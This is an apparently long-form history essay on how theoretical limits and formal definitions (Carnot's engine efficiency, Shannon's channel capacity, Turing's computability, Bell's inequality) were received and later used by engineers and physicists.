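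Without Hamilton's mechanics, physicists would probably have solved the hydrogen atom at about the same date but taken some years longer to work out how to treat everything else. Between July 1925 and the spring of 1926, they went from Heisenberg's arrays to two complete versions of quantum theory and a proof that the two agreed. They could move so fast because textbooks already contained Hamilton's mechanics, which worked for any number of particles in any coordinates, and a quantum theory built on it was just as general.

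## Limits stated before anyone could reach them: Carnot and Shannon

Hamilton gave physicists a second way to calculate what they could already calculate, while the French engineer Sadi Carnot and the American mathematician Claude Shannon found limits on what engineers could achieve. In 1824 Carnot argued that there is a maximum to the work any engine can get from a given amount of heat, and in 1948 Shannon worked out how fast anyone can send messages reliably through a noisy channel. Neither could tell an engineer how to build something that came close to the limit.

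A limit can be useful long before anyone reaches it. In MIT News, the physicist Robert Jaffe gives the example of engineers redesigning an engine that is 35% efficient. If the best possible efficiency is 50%, it may not be feasible to push much further, but if it is 80%, they have plenty of room to improve. They can also reject any proposal that promises more than the limit allows. But engineers have to know about the limit and believe it, and hardly any did in Carnot's case.

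### The ideal engine

By 1824 steam engines drained mines, drove mills and moved ships, but nobody knew how efficient they could become. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned about 0.5% of its fuel's heat into work and James Watt's of 1776 about 2.5%, according to David Jordan's essay in Asimov Press' *Limit Thinking*. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, Carnot asked whether engines could keep improving indefinitely, and whether air or alcohol vapour might work better than steam.

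Like most physicists of his day, Carnot treated heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that nobody could create or destroy. He compared an engine to a waterfall. Water does work by dropping to a lower level, and caloric does work by dropping from a hot body to a cold one, so an engine needs somewhere cold as well as a fire. His ideal engine is a cylinder of gas with a piston, plus a hot body and a cold body that stay at fixed temperatures. It repeats four steps:

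1. The gas touches the hot body and expands, drawing in heat and staying at the hot temperature.
2. Someone takes the hot body away. The gas goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The gas touches the cold body while the piston compresses it, and gives up heat.
4. Someone takes the cold body away. Further compression warms the gas to where it started.

The gas pushes harder when it is hot, so it does more work while expanding than is needed to compress it again. The engine wastes no potential work, because heat never passes between bodies at noticeably different temperatures. For the same reason, it can run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. A real engine built this way would be too slow to be useful, since heat hardly flows without a temperature difference.

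Carnot's proof that no engine can beat this one depends on running it backwards. Suppose it gets 19 units of work from 100 units of heat, and somebody invents a rival that gets 25 from the same heat between the same two temperatures. 19 of the rival's 25 units could drive Carnot's engine in reverse. On the caloric theory, this would put all 100 units of heat back into the hot body. Both engines could then start again, with 6 units of work left over that came from nothing. Carnot thought perpetual motion impossible, so he concluded that no such rival could exist. The argument works for any gas or vapour, so the most work a given amount of heat can do depends only on the two temperatures.

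### The formula, and Carnot's own number

Carnot did not have the modern formula, which requires giving up caloric. De Oliveira (2025), in *Reflections of Sadi Carnot*, explains how the German physicist Rudolf Clausius got there from 1850 onwards. Clausius rejected Carnot's assumption that the engine passes on all the heat it takes in. If it takes in $Q_h$ and gives out $Q_c$, the difference has become work. But he kept the principle that only the temperatures matter, which means that the ratio $Q_c/Q_h$ depends on them alone. Now run two ideal engines in a chain, so that the second takes in what the first gives out. Their ratios multiply, and this is possible for every chain only if each ratio has the form $T_c/T_h$, where $T$ is some function of temperature. That function can serve as a temperature scale, and it turns out to be degrees Celsius plus about 273. The efficiency is

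$$\frac{\text{work}}{Q_h} = 1 - \frac{Q_c}{Q_h} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}.$$

For a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, Carnot's limit on efficiency is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. With those temperatures, no improvement to the valves or the piston can raise the engine's efficiency above that limit.

The proof needed repair as well. If the rival turns 25 units of heat into work and Carnot's engine turns 19, running them together takes 6 units of heat out of the cold body and turns them completely into work, instead of creating work from nothing as in the original proof. Energy conservation permits that, so Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) had to rule it out with a separate law, now called the second law of thermodynamics.

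Carnot estimated that a kilogram of carbon could raise at most 3,920 cubic metres of water by one metre. The best engines in the Cornish mines raised 195, a twentieth of that. But his limit was higher than energy conservation allows. He put the heat of the fuel at 7,000 units (kilocalories, in modern terms), which could raise only about 2,990 cubic metres even if all of it became work. His figure for the work done by heat falling through a single degree near 100 °C was within 3% of the modern one, but he added up a thousand such falls as though all the heat were still there for each of them. He halved the total for safety, and it was still too high. For a fire at 1,000 °C and surroundings at 0 °C, the modern limit is 79% of the heat, and the Cornish engines reached about a twelfth of that limit. Anyone who had used Carnot's number would still have concluded, correctly, that engines could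 be improved a great deal.

### What engine builders did without it

Apart from obituaries, only three people are known to have mentioned Carnot's book in its first ten years. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Nicolas Leonard Sadi Carnot* (2008), the engineer Pierre-Simon Girard gave it a long and favourable review before the Academy of Sciences, covering its conclusions but not its reasoning. The chemist Nicolas Clément recommended it to his students, and Jean-Victor Poncelet cited it in a textbook on industrial mechanics. Carnot died of cholera in 1832, at 36, and the publisher still had copies of the book in 1835.

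Engineers had little reason to read it. Carnot's practical advice was to heat the steam as much as possible, cool it as much as possible, and make sure it cools by expanding. Good builders already did this. Arthur Woolf's engines expanded the steam in two cylinders, one after the other, and Richard Trevithick's used high pressure. Carnot described both with approval and explained why they worked. Cornish engineers kept improving their engines by trial and comparison after 1824, and in an 1835 test an engine at the Fowey Consols mine did nearly twice as well as the best Carnot had reported.

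Carnot's 1824 book could have saved some inventors trouble. Inventors had built engines to run on alcohol vapour because it has a higher pressure than steam at the same temperature. Carnot pointed out that this gave no gain in power and that the higher pressure was just another nuisance. He also gave reasons for dropping engines driven by the expansion of metal bars. Anyone who read the book could have used this advice, but there is no sign that any inventor changed plans because of it. Carnot himself warned that saving fuel was often less important than safety, durability and low cost, so even a builder who accepted the limit might reasonably have ignored it.

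Physicists had less excuse for neglecting Carnot's book, which derived several new results about gases. One was that the difference between a gas's heat capacity at constant pressure and at constant volume is the same for all gases. Pierre Dulong established another by experiment in 1828 without mentioning Carnot. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography suggests that physicists distrusted the book because it relied on caloric and on a law about steam that experimenters disproved in 1827.

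### From Clapeyron to Diesel

The engineer Émile Clapeyron rescued the theory in 1834. He rewrote it in algebra, drew the engine's cycle as a loop on a graph of pressure against volume, and derived an equation for how the pressure of a vapour rises with temperature. Translations followed in English in 1837 and German in 1843. For a while almost everyone who used Carnot's ideas had them from Clapeyron, because they could not find the book. De Oliveira notes that Karl Holtzmann in 1845, Kelvin in 1848 and Clausius in 1850 all reported looking for a copy without success. (Kelvin had one by 1849.)

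Kelvin used Carnot's theory in 1848 to define a temperature scale that doesn't depend on mercury, air or any other substance in a thermometer. The following year he published an account of the theory with new measurements on steam. By then James Joule's experiments seemed to show that friction creates heat, which caloric theory forbids. Kelvin admitted the conflict but still thought Carnot's assumption was the most probable foundation. Clausius saw in 1850 that he could drop caloric and keep Carnot's limit, and he later developed the concept of entropy from the corrected theory. Carnot had come to doubt caloric too. In private notes he calculated how much work a unit of heat is equivalent to and got within about 15% of the right value, but his brother did not publish the notes until 1878.

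Carnot's theory survived its mistake because the part Clausius kept did not depend on the part he discarded. Salvi and Schettino (2019), in *Sadi Carnot’s Réflexions and the foundation of thermodynamics*, compare this with Mendeleev's periodic table, which arranged the elements by weight and survived the discovery that weight was not what mattered.

Rudolf Diesel gave Carnot's theory as the rationale for his engine, which reached 26% efficiency when he tested it in 1897, 73 years after Carnot's book. He gave up his plan to follow Carnot's cycle closely because it needed impractically high pressures. But he kept the aim of a very large temperature range, which he achieved by compressing air until it was hot enough to ignite the fuel. Asimov Press compares two 65-year periods and finds that efficiency rose by about 2 percentage points between Newcomen and Watt, and by about 23 after Carnot.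 That comparison gives Carnot too much credit, since builders improved their engines without using his theory for the first 25 years after 1824. He has a good claim to credit for Diesel's engine, and an even better one for thermodynamics.

### Channel capacity

Shannon studied communication channels, meaning telephone lines, radio links and anything else that carries signals and adds noise to them. Engineers could always reduce errors by repeating the message. If a channel carries bits (zeros and ones) and gets one in a hundred wrong, sending each bit three times and having the receiver take a majority vote cuts the errors to about 3 in 10,000, but the message takes three times as long. More repetition reduces errors further but slows transmission even more, so it was natural to think that perfect reliability would require a speed of zero.

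In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) proved that every channel of the kinds he studied has a capacity, the highest rate at which someone can send messages with as small a chance of error as they like. Below capacity, the sender can make errors rarer without slowing down by coding the message in longer blocks. Above capacity, reliable transmission is impossible. A channel that gets one bit in a hundred wrong has a capacity of 0.92 message bits per transmitted bit, so in principle only about 8% of the transmitted bits need to be used for protection against errors, compared with two thirds in a scheme that sends everything three times.

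For a channel with a range of frequencies $B$ (in hertz), signal power $S$ and steady random noise of power $N$, the capacity in bits per second is

$$C = B\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right).$$

A telephone line with $B$ = 3,000 Hz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 29,900 bits a second, because the base-2 logarithm of 1,001 is 9.97. In 1986 the standard modem for ordinary telephone lines ran at 9,600 bits a second. The 1994 standard reached 28,800 and later 33,600, on lines slightly better than this one.

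### Why the proof supplied no code

A code gives each message of $k$ bits its own string of $n$ symbols, called a codeword. Shannon imagined choosing all $2^k$ codewords at random, with a receiver who picks the codeword closest to the signal that arrives. He then calculated how often this receiver would be wrong, averaged over all the random codes. At any rate $k/n$ below capacity, this average falls towards zero as the codewords get longer. At least one code must be as good as the average, so good codes exist, although Shannon did not design one.

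Engineers couldn't put this to use. A random code has no pattern, so the sender and receiver each need the full list of codewords, and the receiver has to compare the signal with every entry. For $k$ = 100, about a dozen typed characters, the list has $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$, entries. A machine that checked a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to decode one block. Short blocks don't solve the problem, because very low error rates near capacity require long ones, as Peter Elias proved in 1955.

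Elias also showed that almost every randomly chosen code is about as good as the best. The difficulty was finding a good code with enough pattern to decode quickly, because the patterns engineers knew how to exploit made codes worse.

### Forty-five years of closing the gap

Costello and Forney, who both took part in the search, tell its history in *Channel Coding* (2006). Engineers measure a system's distance from the limit in decibels. If the system uses $R$ times the minimum signal power needed at its rate, the gap is $10\log_{10}R$ decibels. A gap of 3 decibels means about twice the necessary power, and 10 decibels means ten times.

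| Scheme | Date | Gap (dB) | Power compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coding | | 7.8 | 6.0 times |
| Golay's code | 1949 | 7.2 | 5.2 times |
| NASA standard for deep space | 1970s | 2.5 | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 0.7 | 1.17 times |
| Improved version of Gallager's codes | 2001 | 0.04 | 1.01 times |

The first four rows are for an error rate of one bit in 100,000. The last is for one in a million, and its gap is measured from the slightly stricter limit for signals that take only two values. By that measure the turbo code's gap was 0.5 decibels. The Swiss mathematician Marcel Golay's code hardly moved towards the limit. It saves 2.3 decibels of energy on each message bit, but nearly half of what it sends is protection against errors, and the limit is lower at that lower rate.

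For about twenty years most researchers looked for codes like Golay's. They used algebra to make the codewords differ in as many places as possible, because a code whose codewords all differ in at least seven places can correct any three errors. This was a clear goal that mathematicians could make progress on, and it led to the Reed-Solomon codes, which later protected the data on compact discs. But it was the wrong goal for reaching capacity. Turbo codes are rather poor by that standard, since some of their codewords differ in few places. Shannon's proof offered a better guide, that a code should look random, and a minority of researchers followed it. The first coded signal in space, sent by the Pioneer 9 probe in 1968, used one of Elias's codes and saved 3.3 decibels, about the same as doubling the transmitter's power.

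In April 1971 the coding theorist Ned Weldon told a workshop in Florida that he and his colleagues were an inbred group cut off from reality, and showed a slide of rats in an overcrowded pen. The meeting became famous as the "coding is dead" workshop. Weldon was roughly right about algebraic coding theory. Engineers could calculate that the best practical systems still used at least twice the power that Shannon's formula required, but they couldn't tell from the formula whether closing that gap would take five years or a hundred. Irwin Jacobs, a founder of the coding company Linkabit, stood up at the back, waved an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney estimate that electronics improved about a millionfold between 1971 and 2006.

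### Gallager's neglected codes

By then an answer had been in print for eight years. Robert Gallager, a student of Elias, had invented low-density parity-check codes in his doctoral thesis and published a book on them in 1963. The sender encodes a message as a long block of bits in which each of many small groups contains an even number of ones. Each bit belongs to only a few groups. The receiver roughly estimates from the noisy signal how likely each bit is to be a one. It then corrects each estimate using the estimates for the other bits in the same groups, and repeats this until the probabilities settle. The work in each round is proportional to the length of the block, whereas decoding a random code takes $2^k$ comparisons.

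The method required far more computation than the electronics of the 1960s could handle. Codex, a company founded in 1962 partly on Gallager's inventions, never seriously considered building it. Michael Tanner generalised the codes in 1981 and remarked that they would suit integrated circuits, but other researchers forgot his paper too. Costello and Forney find the neglect easy to understand in the 1960s and 1970s, but much less so after that. Lack of suitable hardware therefore explains perhaps half of the thirty-year delay, and the rest looks like oversight.

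It ended because Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima invented the turbo code, which they presented at a conference in Geneva in 1993. The sender encodes a message twice with simple codes, shuffling the bits before the second encoding. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two decoders repeatedly exchange probabilities, each passing on only the new information it has computed. Many in the audience assumed that the inventors had made a 3-decibel mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year. Soon afterwards David MacKay in Cambridge and Daniel Spielman at MIT independently rediscovered codes like Gallager's, and other researchers found that these codes work better if some bits belong to many more groups than other bits do. That was the only change to Gallager's design needed to reach the 0.04 decibels of 2001.

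These codes went into mobile phones, satellite television and Ethernet. The survey *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) treats the capacity problem as solved for simple channels with one sender and one receiver, but warns that a code engineers can implement may still be impractical.

### What engineers had from the limit in the meantime

Shannon's theory was useful during its first 45 years. From the start, it gave researchers a precise problem and a way to score every attempt at it, and NASA had a usable code after twenty years. Knowing the gap between existing codes and the limit also helped people decide what to fund. A fraction of a decibel matters a great deal when a spacecraft is far away, and NASA could see that several such gains were still possible. Engineers whose codes are within a tenth of a decibel of the limit know that they can stop looking for large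 savings in power.

Carnot's limit could have done the same for engine builders, but almost nobody used it that way before the 1850s. For them "enabled nothing" is about right, although the cause was mostly neglect. Shannon had plenty of readers almost at once, and the long delay in his case came from the difficulty of the problem. (A calculable limit may be an early sign that a frame is promising, but in Carnot's case hardly anyone noticed it.)

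It is hard to say how much of the later success depended on Shannon. Norbert Wiener and William Tuller arrived at similar formulas for capacity at about the same time, so the formula would soon have appeared without him. The theorem that codes can reach capacity was much more surprising. Berrou was a professor of circuit design. Glavieux had suggested that he build a certain decoder as a chip, and Berrou had read that such a decoder acts as a kind of amplifier for the signal relative to the noise, so he wondered what would happen if he fed its output back in. He might well have tried that without Shannon's theorem. But without the limit, neither he nor his audience in Geneva could have known that almost no further improvement was possible.

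## Philosophical questions turned into mathematics: Turing and Bell

The English mathematician Alan Turing and the physicist John Bell, from Belfast, started from questions that sounded more like philosophy, whereas Carnot and Shannon worked out limits for equipment that engineers were already building. In 1936 Turing gave an exact meaning to the phrase "mechanical procedure" and proved that some mathematical problems have no mechanical solution. In 1964 Bell took up a dispute about whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and found a consequence that experimenters could check. For years, nobody outside mathematics and physics had a use for either result.

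### What a person with pencil and paper can do

In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, for any formula of basic logic, whether it has a proof. Logicians called this the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or "decision problem". The procedure had to be mechanical, like long multiplication, so that anyone could follow it without ingenuity. Mathematicians could have recognised such a procedure without a general definition of "mechanical". Proving that none exists is harder because it requires a definition that covers every possible mechanical procedure, and in 1928 nobody had one.

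Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, got his definition by thinking about a clerk doing sums, the kind of worker then called a "computer". The clerk writes on squared paper, and a single long strip of squares is enough. The number of different symbols must be finite, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in only a few squares at once, and so has to compare 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 digit by digit to see whether they are the same number. Turing also allowed the clerk only a finite number of "states of mind". At each step, the current state of mind and the symbols in view determine whether the clerk changes a symbol, looks at a nearby square or enters a new state of mind.

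A simple machine can do all this. It has a tape divided into squares, scans one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists what to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. *Universality is Ubiquitous* (Davis, 2013) gives the example of a machine that works out whether a number is odd. It reads the digits from left to right, erasing each one, and enters state E after an even digit and state O after an odd one. When it reaches the blank square at the end, it prints 0 if in state E and 1 if in state O. For 943, it passes through O, E and O and prints 1.

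Turing claimed that such machines can compute anything a human clerk can. Nobody can prove this, because it equates an informal idea with a formal one, and Turing admitted that his arguments were bound to be "appeals to intuition". But he showed that his machines could compute π, *e* and many other numbers. Alonzo Church at Princeton had just published a definition of computability that looked very different, and Turing showed that it was equivalent to his own. Later definitions have turned out to be equivalent too, which is a large part of why logicians accept the claim.

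### One machine that can imitate the others

Because a machine's table is finite, anyone can write it as a string of letters or a single whole number. Turing's machine for printing 010101 endlessly has the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

This let him design a universal machine. Its tape begins with a description of another machine, followed by a record of that machine's current state and tape contents. To imitate one step, the universal machine searches the description for the instruction that fits the current state and symbol, then writes an updated record. By repeating this, a machine with one fixed table can do the work of any other machine. According to Davis, people before Turing thought of the machine, the program and the data as separate. Turing's table is a machine if somebody builds it, a program when the universal machine carries it out, and data when the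 universal machine looks up instructions in it.

### Why no program can tell whether every program stops

Modern textbooks state Turing's main result in terms of whether programs stop. Suppose a program H takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether the program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to determine whether P stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no.

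When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Turing's own version was slightly different. His machines were supposed to print the digits of a number for ever, and he asked whether anyone could tell in advance which machines would get stuck. He knew a short proof, but feared it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". So he imagined a machine that goes through the whole numbers in order and uses a supposed tester to pick out those that describe machines that never get stuck. It copies the first digit printed by the first such machine, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches the whole number that describes itself. The tester ought to pass it, because each of its steps so far has come to an end. But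 the next digit it needs is one of its own, which it can work out only by first working out that same digit, so it gets stuck and the tester was wrong.

To answer Hilbert, Turing showed that there is also no general way to tell whether a machine will ever print a 0. He then showed how to write, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A procedure for solving the Entscheidungsproblem could therefore be used to tell whether any machine ever prints a 0, so no such procedure exists.

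From the start, this let mathematicians prove that a problem had no mechanical solution. Church had published the same answer to Hilbert a little before Turing, and Emil Post in New York described nearly the same machine in 1936 without knowing of Turing's work. Post's paper had no universal machine, but Daylight (2014), in *A Turing Tale*, reports that Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges believes the universal machine would also have come to light in some form without Turing.

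### Did the paper shape the first computers?

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a plan for an electronic computer that would keep its instructions and numbers in the same memory. Computers built this way were later called "stored-program" computers, and the first to run was the Manchester "Baby" in 1948. A universal Turing machine also keeps another machine's instructions on the same tape as its calculations, and historians disagree about whether von Neumann got the idea from it.

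The logician Martin Davis learned to program an early computer, the ORDVAC, in 1951, shortly after teaching a course on Turing machines, and saw that he was practising the same craft. In his preface to Sommaruga and Strahm's *Turing's Revolution* (2015), he recalls insisting in the 1980s that the universal machine in Turing's paper had supplied "the underlying model" for stored-program computers, against the prevailing view among American historians. In a 1947 lecture, Turing himself had called digital computers practical versions of the universal machine.

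In 1956 Howard Aiken, who designed an early computer at Harvard, said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for making out a department store's bills, it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever encountered. Davis liked to quote this remark and thought Aiken had failed to grasp Turing's 1936 paper. He was right, but as Daylight points out, Aiken had been building computers successfully without it.

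The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014) that the *First Draft* would have been the same if Turing had never written his paper, except perhaps for its circuit notation, which von Neumann borrowed from two authors who had cited Turing. EDVAC could go directly to any numbered cell in its memory, while Turing's machine had to move along its tape one square at a time. Von Neumann's programs changed the addresses in their own instructions as they ran, but Turing never described a machine that alters its own instructions. By 1945, several machines that read their instructions from paper tape were already running. Von Neumann knew these machines well, and their builders had not drawn on Turing's work.

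Later evidence has complicated this without overturning it. In *Von Neumann Thought Turing's Universal Machine was 'Simple and Neat'* (2020), Haigh and Priestley describe a typescript of three lectures on fast computing in which von Neumann explains the universal machine clearly. He warns that the comparison with a real computer fails because nobody can wait forever for an answer. He never mentioned the universal machine in his design reports of 1945 and 1946, or in the letters and speeches in which he argued for building such computers. They date the lectures to the summer or autumn of 1945, after he had written the *First Draft*.

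In *Turing and Von Neumann*, Copeland and Fan (2023) date the lectures earlier and think von Neumann used Turing's machine to work out how a computer could fetch and obey its own instructions. They point out that the third lecture includes a circuit for adding binary numbers that also appears in von Neumann's private notes, and that he had the design by March 1945. But a lecturer can reuse a diagram for months, so the notes show only how early the lecture could have been given.

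Haigh has the stronger argument about the American machines. Von Neumann evidently knew the paper and may have found it encouraging, but nobody has identified a feature of EDVAC that he could have got only from Turing. The paper mattered more in Britain, where Turing designed the ACE computer for the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory's director, Charles Darwin (a grandson of the naturalist), wrote that the possibility of the new machine had started from Turing's paper. But Turing designed the ACE after reading the *First Draft*.

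Computer builders mainly needed a large, fast and reliable memory. J. Presper Eckert in Pennsylvania proposed storing bits as pulses travelling through tubes of mercury, and Freddie Williams in Manchester stored them as spots of charge on a cathode ray tube. In a 1945 note, Turing explained that the tape in his paper would not suit a practical machine, because finding something on a tape takes longer as more is stored on it.

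### Was Turing trying to build better computers?

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, cites Turing to defend studying powerful AI agents mathematically before they exist. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he writes that Turing was trying to understand computation "so that we could actually build better computers" and obviously had considerable experience with computers.

In 1936 there were no electronic computers to improve, and the computers in Turing's paper are people. Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, finds nothing in the text to suggest that Turing had a physical device in mind. A footnote discusses the ink on the tape, but it treats a printed symbol as a set of points in a square and defines the distance between two symbols by how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. A friend joked at the time that the universal machine would need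 the Albert Hall to house it. Hodges thinks Turing may have been privately interested in building one, but says there is no direct evidence for it. The testimony usually quoted to show that he was interested comes from his teacher Max Newman, who wrote that Turing was "even then interested" in the possibility. But Newman wrote this in a 1954 obituary, when computers were already familiar.

Turing worked on two calculating devices before the war, an electrical multiplier and a machine with gear wheels for studying the Riemann zeta function. According to Corry, the universal machine played no part in either.

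Altair is right that Turing didn't need experiments. By 1945 Turing wanted to build computers, but in 1936 he was answering a question that mathematicians had already posed precisely enough for a proof to settle. His success shows that work done for reasons internal to mathematics can prove useful elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence that theorists can aim at a technology nobody has built yet and find the right concepts for it.

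### How programmers came to use it

In the 1950s, a few American programmers who wanted a theory of their craft took up Turing's work. Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol, in *Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?* (2015), name John Carr, Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis, all influential members of the Association for Computing Machinery. An important source for them was the logician Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, which reworked Turing's 1936 paper. Programmers were already using programs in place of circuits without the theory. By the end of the decade, Carr and Gorn were using the universal machine to explain why hardware and programming languages are interchangeable, so that whatever one person builds into the circuits, another can do in a program.

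Even Davis was slow to see the connection. His 1958 textbook was one of the first to mention the universal machine as a model for real computers, but he gave it one page and told readers they could skip it. When the ACM named its main award after Turing in 1966, most people in computing hardly knew who he was. Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol suggest that a young profession wanted a founder, and that a theorist suited the people in charge.

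Turing's 1936 paper became practically useful two or three decades later, to people whose profession did not exist when it was published. Because of Turing's proof, designers of software that checks other software know they can't catch every endless loop without sometimes raising a false alarm, so they look for methods that work on most programs. From the 1960s, theorists put limits on how many steps a Turing machine may take and used those limits to classify problems by difficulty. Cryptographers rely on that theory when they argue that a code is hard to break.

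### The argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for most measurements, and it has no state in which a particle has both an exact position and an exact momentum. Bell took up a dispute among physicists about whether particles really lack these properties or the theory merely fails to describe them.

Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics is incomplete. They imagined two particles that interact and then fly apart, in a state where the difference between their positions and the sum of their momenta are both exactly known. Quantum mechanics allows this because $x_1 - x_2$ and $p_1 + p_2$ commute, even though position and momentum don't commute for either particle. The two particles contribute $i\hbar$ and $-i\hbar$ to the commutator, which cancel.

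Someone who measures either the position or the momentum of the first particle can work out the exact value of the same quantity for the second. Einstein and his co-authors assumed that if you can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the particle, the particle really has that quantity. They also assumed that measuring one particle does not disturb another far away. On these assumptions, the second particle must have had both an exact position and an exact momentum all along, which quantum mechanics cannot describe.

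Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen anticipated the objection that, because nobody can make both measurements on the first particle, only the property actually predicted is real. They replied that what is real about the second particle would then depend on which measurement somebody chooses to make on the first, and they thought no reasonable definition of reality could allow this.

Niels Bohr published his reply a few months later. He agreed that the measurement exerts no physical force on the distant particle, but he argued that the choice of what to measure on the first particle still affects which predictions anyone can meaningfully make about the second. For Bohr, the word "position" has a meaning only in an experiment set up to measure position, and that setup rules out the one needed for momentum. He therefore thought it was a mistake to combine the results of two experiments that nobody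 can perform on the same pair.

The two sides agreed about the result of every measurement. Most physicists assumed that Bohr had won, seldom cited the 1935 paper, and continued with their calculations. In 1954 Wolfgang Pauli wrote to Max Born that worrying about whether something unknowable exists was like asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle.

### From the argument to a number

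In 1952 David Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions, although John von Neumann was widely thought to have proved such theories impossible twenty years earlier. Bell worked at CERN in Geneva and studied the foundations of quantum theory mostly in his spare time. He noticed that in Bohm's version a measurement in one place instantly affects particles elsewhere, and he wondered whether every theory of this kind must do the same. In 1964, on leave in the United States, he proved that it must.

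The easiest proof to follow uses a version published in 1969 by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. A source emits pairs of photons, sending one to the left and one to the right. On the left, an experimenter sets a polarising filter to one of two angles, $a$ or $a'$, and records +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't. On the right, a second experimenter does the same with angles $b$ and $b'$.

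Suppose Einstein was right. Then each photon carries values that fix its result at every angle, and the setting on one side makes no difference to the result on the other. Call the left photon's two values $A$ and $A'$ and the right photon's $B$ and $B'$. For any pair,

$$AB + AB' + A'B - A'B' = A(B + B') + A'(B - B').$$

$B$ and $B'$ are each +1 or −1. If they are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2, and if they differ it is the other way round. The whole expression therefore comes to either 2 or −2 for every pair. Its average over many pairs can't be more than 2. If $E(a,b)$ stands for the average product of the results at settings $a$ and $b$, then

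$$S = E(a,b) + E(a,b') + E(a',b) - E(a',b') \le 2.$$

The experimenters can test only one of the four combinations of settings on each pair of photons, so each of the four averages comes from a different set of pairs. The argument therefore also assumes that their choice of settings is independent of the values the photons carry.

Quantum mechanics predicts something else. For suitably prepared photons, $E$ is the cosine of twice the angle between the two filters. Take $a$ = 0°, $a'$ = 45°, $b$ = 22.5° and $b'$ = −22.5°. Three of the combinations then have filters 22.5° apart, and the fourth has them 67.5° apart, so

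$$S = 3\cos 45^\circ - \cos 135^\circ = 4 \times 0.707 \approx 2.83.$$

If photons have fixed values, at most 75% of pairs on average can give the desired result, which is agreement in three of the four combinations and disagreement in the other. Quantum mechanics predicts about 85%. Nobody can use the difference to send a message, because each experimenter alone sees only a random sequence of passes and failures.

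Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had considered only cases where one measurement predicts the other perfectly. Fixed values easily explain these cases, just as they do when a pair of gloves is split between two cities and seeing one glove reveals which hand the other fits. Bell found the conflict by considering intermediate angles, where the photons agree only some of the time. The algebra is school-level, but nobody did it for 29 years.

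### Experiments that few physicists wanted

Bell published his theorem in a new journal called *Physics*, which closed a few years later. He said he chose it partly because it didn't charge authors, and he didn't like to ask his American hosts to pay. His version required the two photons to agree perfectly whenever the filters were parallel, which no real equipment could achieve. The 1969 version removed that requirement.

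Clauser had come across Bell's paper as a graduate student at Columbia. By his own account, when he told Richard Feynman that he wanted to test quantum mechanics, Feynman threw him out of his office. Clauser eventually did the experiment, but he never obtained a permanent professorship. When Alain Aspect went to Geneva in the 1970s to discuss his own planned experiment, Bell first asked him whether he had a permanent job. Much of the discussion took place in a mimeographed newsletter, *Epistemological Letters*, because journals were reluctant to publish it. In 1973 the editor of the *Physical Review* told referees to be strict with papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics that had no new experimental consequences.

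That policy made some sense, since most such papers went nowhere, but it would have been a poor reason to reject Bell's. Experimenters could use his theorem to work out exactly which measurements to make. In 1967 Carl Kocher and Eugene Commins at Berkeley had measured pairs of photons from calcium atoms, but only with the filters parallel or at right angles, where the conflict between quantum mechanics and fixed values does not show up. Clauser and Stuart Freedman rebuilt the apparatus, set the filters at intermediate angles, and in 1972 found the result that quantum mechanics predicts, more than six standard deviations from what fixed values allow. A Harvard experiment soon afterwards contradicted quantum mechanics, but Clauser repeated it in 1976 and got the quantum result, as did Edward Fry and Randall Thompson in Texas with a better source.

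Aspect and his colleagues near Paris measured $S$ as about 2.70 in 1982, the value quantum mechanics predicted for their imperfect filters. In another experiment that year, they changed the settings while the photons were in flight, so that no signal travelling at the speed of light could carry one side's setting to the other in time. But they changed the settings in a regular rhythm rather than at random. They also detected only a small fraction of the photons, so a determined sceptic could suppose that the missing ones would have brought $S$ below 2. Researchers in Innsbruck fixed the first problem in 1998, and a group in Colorado fixed the second in 2001 by using trapped ions instead of photons.

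No experiment fixed both problems until 2015. At Delft, Ronald Hanson's group used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and chose the settings at random, so late that light could not carry them from one diamond to the other before the measurements ended. In 245 trials they found $S$ = 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. That is fairly weak evidence alone, but a few weeks later groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, published much stronger results with photons, thanks to new superconducting detectors. The one remaining loophole is that the particles' values and the experimenters' choices were somehow coordinated in advance, which no experiment can completely exclude. Bell died in 1990, and Clauser, Aspect and Anton Zeilinger, who led the Innsbruck and Vienna groups, shared the Nobel Prize in 2022.

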